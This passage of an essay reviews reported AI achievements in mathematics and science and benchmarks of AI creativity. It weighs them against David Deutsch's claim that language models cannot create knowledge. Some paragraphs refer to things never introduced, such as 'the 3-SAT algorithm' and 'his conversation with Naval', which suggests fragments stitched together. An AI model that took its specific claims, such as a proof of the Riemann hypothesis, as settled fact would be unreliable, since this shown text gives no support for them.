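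Larger products need larger grids, or most points will be too close to the edge to have all their neighbours. With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a fixed number. Because log log n grows without limit, the exponent tends to 1, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), which is far above the conjectured one.

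For some fixed δ above zero, the AI's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n. The original proof did not give a value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that it can be 0.014. That means about one per cent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The advantage over Erdős's grid appears only for enormous n. If c is about 0.69, the value for the standard grid, the two formulas cross when log log n is about 50, at which point n has more than 10^21 digits.

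### How the proof uses number theory

Mathematicians can describe Erdős's grid with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to a grid point. Among these numbers, the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which corresponds to the point (3/5, 4/5), at distance exactly 1 from the origin. So each prime that splits gives a direction for a step of length exactly 1, and combining several primes gives many such directions. But each additional prime makes the denominators larger, which requires a finer grid with more points.

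The AI replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime can split into f mirror-image pairs of factors, compared with one pair in the Gaussian case, where f = 1. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations for one prime and 2^(tf) for t primes.

Many of these combinations don't correspond to actual numbers in the field, because factorisation in such fields can break down. Number theorists sort the combinations into classes, and the number of classes, h, measures how badly factorisation breaks down. Any two combinations in the same class differ by a factor that is an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a direction of length exactly 1. The largest class contains at least 2^(tf)/h combinations. If h is at most H^f for some fixed H, there are at least (2^t/H)^f directions, which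 grows exponentially with f when 2^t is greater than H.

These directions still have to connect points in the plane. The relevant numbers from K would crowd together without limit if we plotted them there directly. The proof instead gives each number f complex coordinates, one for each of f ways of reading the field as ordinary complex numbers. The points form a regular lattice in this higher-dimensional space. The fields have a special symmetry that makes each direction move a point by exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius R, and discards all coordinates but one. This leaves a set of distinct points in the plane, with the distances of 1 intact.

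OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* completes the argument with two bounds. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf), where B depends on R and on the chosen primes but not on f. If the lattice is positioned suitably, the average point has at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at distance 1, where e^γ = 2^t/H. Together, these bounds show that the average point has at least n^(γ/2B) such neighbours, a fixed power of n.

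The argument needs an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows while the same primes keep splitting completely and H stays fixed. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that infinite towers of fields of this kind exist, and Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire later showed how to control which primes split in them. The AI's paper uses a version of their method.

### Why mathematicians had missed it

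*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the AI's proof that nine mathematicians checked and simplified, with a commentary by each. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks a person would have had to meet four unlikely conditions to find it: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think other number fields worth a long exploration, and know the relevant theory of towers. In April, Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, in reply to people who had wrongly concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial because AI had solved several much easier ones. The AI solved it about a month later.

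The problem was also misleading for anyone who did try number fields. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to fix one field and take larger and larger regions of it. Every field then gives exactly Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that a field of higher degree would help. The bound improves only when the region stays the same size and the degree grows. Jacob Tsimerman, of the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase, but calls that a "very scary dynamic" that often fails after taking up a lot of time.

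OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* gives an edited account of how the model reached the idea. The model first tried many constructions. One used all 2^d sums of subsets of d unit vectors as points, which gives only about ½ n log₂ n pairs at distance 1. Another used the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which turned out to give Erdős's grid again. The model also noted that algebraic coordinates could always produce the best arrangements, but that their degree might be enormous. It then suggested that this large degree might be a source of counterexamples, and that number fields "deserve a closer look".

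### What people did, and what was new

According to OpenAI, an AI wrote the problem statement that the model received, which asked for a proof or a disproof and ruled out partial progress. OpenAI's researchers read the output closely only after an AI grading system had rated it as very probably correct. According to *OpenAI produces a counterexample to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI researcher Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, also of OpenAI, verified the proof. OpenAI also says that it had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that the model was general-purpose, without special training in mathematics or a surrounding program to search for proofs.

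People contributed a good deal after the model finished. The published paper is their edited version and reproduces the model's original answer in full. Sawin found that one splitting prime is enough, where the model had used many. The nine mathematicians do not dispute that the model's original argument was correct, but they described it as "unnecessarily subtle", and their complete proof takes only a few pages.

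Mathematicians disagree about how much of the idea was new. The unusual step was to let the degree grow without limit, which had a few precedents in other problems. Melanie Matchett Wood, of Harvard, thinks the group that read the AI's proof would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one, though she says nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had not invented something fundamentally new. "It just executed like an amazing mathematician," he said. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at Toronto, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

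The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested measuring this by how long a series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that this series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof, which nearly solved Erdős's related problem on distinct distances. He acknowledges that this is speculative. Tsimerman adds that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

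Wood also objected that the AI's paper did not properly credit earlier work with closely related ideas, which would be "professional malpractice" for a human author who knew that work. In June, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work. Credit for earlier work affects any estimate of how much people contributed, because a model's training text may include most of the relevant literature.

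### Thousands of problems at once

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observed that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in October. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 per cent.

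It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers have to find any mistakes in the others themselves. Wood had raised a similar concern in May, writing that the unit distance result does not show how often AI had wrongly claimed a proof.

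### Encouragement from a non-mathematician

The Riemann zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of its zeros, apart from some that are easy to locate, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

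Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped with Claude's initial scepticism. Nobody had asked for a better bound on the share of zeros. Claude arrived at that problem while working on the hypothesis.

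The proof combines existing results. In 1973 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery developed methods for studying the zeros by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and several others later showed how to use these methods without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, treating the zeros on the line and any zeros off it together in a single space of functions, and bounded how many must be on the line. Anthropic considers this joint treatment the step that made the earlier work usable for the new bound.

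Copies of Claude looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already published it. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, then checked the paper and wrote a shorter version. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

### Computer scientists who checked and simplified

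A November paper on minimum spanning trees describes its authors' own part unusually directly. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as towns that need an electricity grid. Since the 1990s, a method that makes random choices has done this in time proportional to the number of possible links. That is about as fast as an algorithm can be, since it has to read them all. For decades, nobody knew whether a method without random choices could do the same.

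Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented one that can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

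### The Jacobian conjecture

In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public, to refute a conjecture that the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its modern form in 1939. It concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to a new point using polynomials, which are sums of products such as 2x − 3x²y. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map must be reversible too, so no two points can land in the same place.

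Alpöge's map has three components:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For the second point, for example, the third component is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The example refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

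Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample almost at once in the proof assistant Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others verified it in Lean on the same day. The map may still have been hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculated that roughly 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. Three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients between them to adjust, so Tao thought a brute-force search was unlikely to succeed.

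Tao also explained why the counterexample works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the two polynomials share no root, we can still tell which root came from the linear one after a small change to the pair. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not as a whole. A carefully chosen family of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and this gives the counterexample. Tao says he has no completely satisfying geometric reason for this coincidence.

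People supplied most of this understanding after the map appeared. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) records that one mathematician extended the map to an infinite family a day later, and another explained it geometrically three days after that. Gao then constructed examples in every higher dimension. The main idea was his own, and he had some help from Fable 5 on the proofs. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the polynomial x + x²y and reaches essentially the same map by simple steps. The paper's author had thought it too much to hope that x + x²y itself could be part of a counterexample, but it can.

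Alpöge's share is harder to judge. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that he credited Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, with asking about the problem, and Fable with working on it during the football World Cup final. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic published the model's reasoning at first. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a forum user called SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct it by having one copy of Fable write hints from the known answer and another copy follow them. This shows how the model could reach the answer with guidance, but not how it originally got there. In Roytburg's (2026) *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, Mathew said anyone can check that the example is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

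In an earlier case, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, had worked on for several weeks. In a March paper titled *Claude's Cycles*, which Willison (2026) quotes, Knuth welcomed a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

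### The Riemann hypothesis

When Anthropic announced the 67.2 per cent result in August, it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Deutsch had named this problem in his conversation with Naval as one that would prove him wrong. The proof makes the August bound obsolete, since it shows that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

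The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), after several independent checks. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with his own computer checks.

Alpöge contributed more to the search than Sumner had in August. By his own account, he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). His account leaves open how much of the decisive idea was his. A computer check cannot settle this, because it confirms only that the proof's steps are valid.

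### Drug hypotheses and laboratory work

Outside mathematics, a system usually cannot confirm its own ideas by computation, so people have to run experiments. *Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, combines AI agents that search the scientific literature with an agent that analyses data. The researchers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

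Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs and a laboratory experiment to test them. People ran the experiment on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the measurements and used them to propose more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, increased the clearing of debris. Robin then proposed an experiment on gene activity to find out why. The researchers ran it, and Robin's analysis pointed to increased activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells.

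The researchers credit Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of their paper. They chose the disease and did all the physical work. They had no equivalent of Lean to check whether the idea was right. The result was in cells, and it would take a clinical trial to establish that ripasudil helps patients.

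## How do AI systems score on tests of creativity and research judgement?

The discoveries of 2026 give a good idea of what AI systems can do at their best, but little idea of how often they fail, because companies mostly publish successes. Controlled tests give every system the same problems and count the failures too. Some tests of creativity measure how well systems propose ideas, the first half of Popper's scheme, and others measure how well they criticise them, the second half. Researchers have also begun to test judgement about which experiments to run, which involves both proposing and criticising ideas.

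### Inventing infinite structures

Psychologists commonly define a creative solution as one that is original and effective. This definition is looser than Deutsch's because it does not require an explanation, but it is still hard to test. An answer that looks original may come from the model's training text, and people may disagree about whether it is good.

In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) tried to avoid both problems with a mathematical task. The task concerns sets with one operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The solver is given a law that must hold for every choice of elements, such as x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ y). This law holds if u ⋄ v always equals u, but the laws in ALPS are longer and much harder to satisfy. A set with a single element satisfies every law, so the solver has to decide whether any larger set satisfies the given one, and prove the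 answer.

Xie and colleagues kept only laws that have no finite solution with more than one element, because a computer can find a finite solution without creativity by trying every possible operation on two elements, then three, and so on. Their proofs use the fact that if a rule maps a finite set to itself and sends different elements to different elements, it must reach every element. This can fail for infinite sets. For example, adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never gives 0. If a law combined with the fact about finite sets forces all elements to be equal, any solution with more than one element must be infinite, and the solver has to invent it.

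Xie and colleagues test originality through their choice of problems rather than anyone's opinion of the answers, and proof-checking software decides whether an answer is correct. Their program can generate unlimited new laws, so testers can use laws that did not exist when developers trained the model. No known general method solves these laws. Eight configurations of leading automated provers settled only 114 of a pool of 4,141 laws, 91 of them within 30 seconds and the other 23 when allowed 20 times as long.

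The solver describes an infinite structure with a short list of equations. These must be strong enough to imply the law, but weak enough to allow at least two different elements. For one hard law, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed two equations:

- y ⋄ (x ⋄ y) = x
- x ⋄ (z ⋄ y) = x ⋄ y

They do imply the law. But by the first equation, any element t equals y ⋄ (t ⋄ y), which equals y ⋄ y by the second. All elements are therefore equal, so the proposal fails.

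OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the three models in the test, failed on all 25 hard laws, and 23 of its final answers were too strong in this way. It also attempted 63 easy laws, where it only had to show in a few steps that all elements are equal. It proved 6 of them without hints and 9 (14 per cent) with hints. In a second run with hints, it solved only one of those nine.

These scores are weak evidence about current AI. The three models date from spring 2025, long before the models that produced the 2026 discoveries. There is no human baseline. Nobody knows which of the 25 hard laws have an infinite solution, so some of the structures o3 failed to build may not exist.

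### Connecting known facts

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,061 puzzles from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz game in which a team of six has 60 seconds to agree on an answer. Contestants need general knowledge and must see how apparently unrelated facts fit together. Each puzzle has an official answer, and a language model judged whether each response matched it. Because the correct answers are already known, any creativity lies in how the solver reaches them.

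To separate creative ability from knowledge, the researchers also tested models on 352 questions from the same game that need only facts. Every model did worse on the creative puzzles. The gap in English ranged from 6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. In many wrong answers, the model had recalled the relevant facts but missed the connection between them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 76.0 per cent in English and 85.7 per cent in Russian. The Russian score may be too high, because the questions have been online for years and the researchers found signs that the model had memorised some. Memorisation does not explain all of the results, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 21 per cent in English without reasoning first and 53 per cent with a medium amount of reasoning.

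Ismayilzada and colleagues did not test people. They take 100 per cent as an implicit human ceiling because at least one expert team solved each puzzle in the original game. But a puzzle that only one team in fifty solved would meet that condition, so a typical team might score well below the best model.

Both benchmarks reward a single good idea. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different ideas a model considers. The researchers drew ten possible continuations from the model at each step of a problem and grouped those with the same meaning. The score is the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. H is 0 if all ten continuations express the same idea, and log 5, or about 1.6, if they divide equally among five ideas. A separate panel of AI judges assessed whether the final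 solution worked.

Larger and newer models did not produce a wider range of ideas, and some produced a narrower one. Tan and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may discourage variety. However, the comparison covered mostly older open models, and variety alone is easy to get, since making a model pick words more randomly also raised the score.

### Finding counterexamples

A system that proposes ideas well but criticises them badly would lack half of Popper's scheme. In February 2025 language models seemed to fit that description. For *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 subtly wrong programs submitted to programming competitions. For each one, a model had to find an input that made it give the wrong answer, and a computer checked the program's output against that of a correct solution. The researchers removed programs that random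 testing could break within a minute, so the model had to work out where the program's reasoning went wrong.

The best models were worse at finding flaws in other people's programs than at writing correct ones. They found counterexamples for fewer than 9 per cent of the incorrect programs, and showing models the correct solution made little difference. One of the best models, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a competition rating that implied it could solve about 48 per cent of the same problems from scratch.

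AI systems have since refuted the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, so a weakness in o3-mini is poor evidence for the strong incapacity premise, which concerns what further training could achieve. But the two refutations don't show how reliably current models criticise, because we don't know how many other attempts failed. Recent evidence on this comes from tests in which models had to judge the results of their own experiments.

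### TasteVal and research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests what researchers call "taste", which it defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures the last two with eight tasks from AI research, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published a similar task that is not part of the test. The goal is to choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts new text as well as possible. Every language counts equally, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

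Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to test judgement separately from programming skill. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one graphics chip and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed. Every Researcher works with the same programming AI, which is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

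For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the human baseline.

The main score is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result:

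compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s ÷ model's hours to reach score s

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes. The score used is the final score of whichever did worse, and that side counts as having used its full 40 hours. If the model takes 20 hours to match the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed only about 2.8 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Good judgement raises a model's multiplier in the same way as a faster chip, by shortening the time it needs to reach a score. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers over runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 1 on another average 2.

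The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, meaning it matched the experts' final scores in about 17 hours on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are few tasks and models did far better on some than on others. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

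Measured against the expert's final score, with no credit for speed, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year, compared with 16 times for the multiplier at its recent pace. The multiplier doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's score. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that experts could also reach.

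Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any smaller gain, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. This is a failure of criticism in Popper's sense, because the model kept ideas that had not survived a proper test.

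### Combining or inventing

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined whether the models' ideas were new. Another AI model searched the literature and sorted 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes:

| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows a published or obvious recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one component |
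| Invented | Contains at least one component that does not exist in the literature |

None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones. Most of the better submissions were Composed. The experts' own submissions were 72 per cent Composed, 20 per cent Tuned and 8 per cent Modified, so none of those was Invented either.

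In *Import AI 476* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the scores as a sign that AI systems are developing the creative intuitions that make up good scientific taste. Jaffe and Sherburn are more cautious. They attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization" and warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. They also made four of the tasks messier, and so closer to ordinary research, by hiding how they would score the result. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favours the experts, who could see the scoring method when they did the tasks.

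### Long tasks and open-ended ones

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less time than a human expert would.

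METR first published time horizons in March 2025. The horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

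According to MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, and Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

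In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which needs a dependable way to tell success from failure. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is good. Sutton's view of discovery predicts the same gap, because he thinks a system needs a way to evaluate its attempts. The gap is therefore at least as consistent with a lack of good feedback as with a lack of creativity.

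Models can also do badly on questions that have definite answers. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from the companies Elorian and Scale AI, has 522 questions about what a picture or short video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Clark reports that people scored 93.1 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 per cent. The two most common mistakes were missing a detail that decides the answer and misidentifying an object, person or role. Those are partly failures of perception, so the low score is weak evidence about models' ability to explain. Clark views the scores more favourably, because many people had expected such questions to need a different kind of AI, with an explicit model of space, and language models already answer about half of them correctly.

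### Test scores and Deutsch's creativity

Deutsch gives most weight to the choice of problem, so he could accept every score here and still deny that any of them measures creativity. TasteVal sets the problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn list the choice of problems among the things it does not measure. METR came closer to testing this choice when it had models design new tests, because the models had to decide what was worth measuring. The models' poor results support Deutsch to some extent, but they would be stronger evidence if METR's staff had judged human-designed tests in the same way.

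Low scores on other tests do little to support his view. He told Patel that he attributes people's low literacy scores to their ideas, interests and culture. If those scores are no evidence against their creativity, GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense is not much evidence against its creativity either. He would need a separate argument that the model's failures have a different cause.

Deutsch also has a reply to most high scores. For example, the people who wrote the quiz puzzles had already made every connection a contestant has to find. ALPS is harder for him to dismiss because nobody has solved its hard laws. A model that solved one by building an infinite structure would have produced something in neither its training text nor the test, although Deutsch could still deny that the structure explains anything.

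Trends matter more than single scores for the strong incapacity premise. If more of the same training can never produce creativity, some measure of it should stay flat while models improve at everything else. The number of Invented submissions in TasteVal has stayed at zero, but the experts also scored zero, and nobody would conclude that they cannot invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to do so. No model before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission in 30, and later models had more. A test like this could count for or against the premise only if experts regularly invented something on it.

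## Do the new discoveries refute the claim?

Deutsch made one prediction specific enough to test, and it failed. He told Naval that he did not expect a model like ChatGPT to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that he would be wrong if one did. Less than three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved it.

A defender can point out that Alpöge, a professional mathematician, guided the work until near the end. That has some weight, since part of the decisive idea may have been his. A weaker defence is that Claude in 2026 had been trained with far more reinforcement learning than ChatGPT in 2023. It is weaker because the strong incapacity premise is about what more training can achieve, and Deutsch's objection to training a system towards a testable objective also applies to reinforcement learning.

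Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had predicted the opposite. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. He predicted AI, but said he couldn't be sure, as he recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026). Popper valued cases like this, where rival views lead to opposite predictions. But the outcome does not show that Häggström is right about creativity, since someone who thought the problem needed only speed and patience would also have predicted AI.

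Two news searches found no comment by Deutsch on the 2026 discoveries. The searches did not cover Hall or other critical rationalists, who may well have responded. The defences below come from other writers or follow from what Deutsch had already said.

### What "only recombining" could mean

According to Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, Deutsch said in September 2025 that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not just repeating or remixing it. Many people have made the same complaint about language models. In a reader discussion of the AI newsletter *The Batch*, a commenter suggested that a model might pass a test on an unfamiliar office task by "recombining seen patterns".

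If this means that a model can only give answers its training text already contained, then a correct answer to an open problem refutes it, and AI systems gave hundreds of those in 2026. If it means that a model builds its answers from components in its training text, nothing could refute it, because the same is true of every proof a person has written. The commenter came close to admitting this by writing that if every testable problem consists of known components, passing a test may only reflect sophisticated pattern matching. The same would apply to a person who passed.

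Deutsch's own definition, that a creative idea was contained in neither the inputs nor the design of the system, has a similar problem. Computer scientists measure the information K(y) in a text y by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p prints y when someone gives it the input x, then

K(y) ≤ K(x) + K(p) + c

where c is a small fixed number. So the output never contains more information, in this sense, than the input and the program together. (Random choices can add information, but only as noise.) If Deutsch is right that some program does whatever a brain does, the same limit applies to people.

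This kind of information has little to do with difficulty, as proofs illustrate. A short program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. The proof it printed would therefore contain hardly more information than the hypothesis and the rules of Lean, but the program would almost certainly not finish within the lifetime of the universe.

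Creativity therefore can't mean adding information in this sense. A more sensible reading is that a creative system finds, with a feasible amount of work, an idea that was practically out of reach from what it started with. The 3-SAT algorithm and the unit distance construction seem to qualify, since specialists had most of the same literature for decades and did not find them. A defender of the claim who disagrees has to name something else that is missing.

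### A proof is not an explanation

One candidate is explanation. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who write on the philosophy of mathematics, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then learn and use. A formal proof doesn't require that understanding, because a computer can check every step. Ball (2026) reports in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* that Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of code and a 250,000-page document, and presents interpreting such proofs as a task for people.

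This argument is persuasive about the 17 million lines. The later version has only 76,000, so most of the original cannot have been essential to why the hypothesis is true. Readable accounts are only beginning to appear, and it's too early to know whether they will contain an explanation that satisfies specialists.

It is much less persuasive about the unit distance problem. The model wrote that proof as an ordinary mathematical argument that mathematicians could follow. The proof also shows why Erdős's grid is not the best arrangement, which is that number fields of high degree supply far more directions for a step of length 1. The nine mathematicians who simplified the proof made that reason easier to see, but it was already in the model's version.

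The Jacobian counterexample lies somewhere in between. Claude produced the map without an explanation, and Tao worked one out afterwards, partly in a long exchange with GPT-5.6, as Alberto describes in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Alberto thinks AI cannot replace people like Tao here, because a discovery has no value to us until a person understands it. That may be true, but it leaves open whether a machine can explain things.

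This defence also cannot save Deutsch's prediction now, because he said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show he was wrong and did not require the proof to be readable.

### No new concepts or branches of mathematics

People inside the AI companies also see something missing. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. Alberto reports that Noam Brown, a researcher there, commented that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success so far. That was soon out of date, because in September the company released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, although mathematicians disputed how much of the credit belonged to people. His remark about new branches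 and conjectures has held up better.

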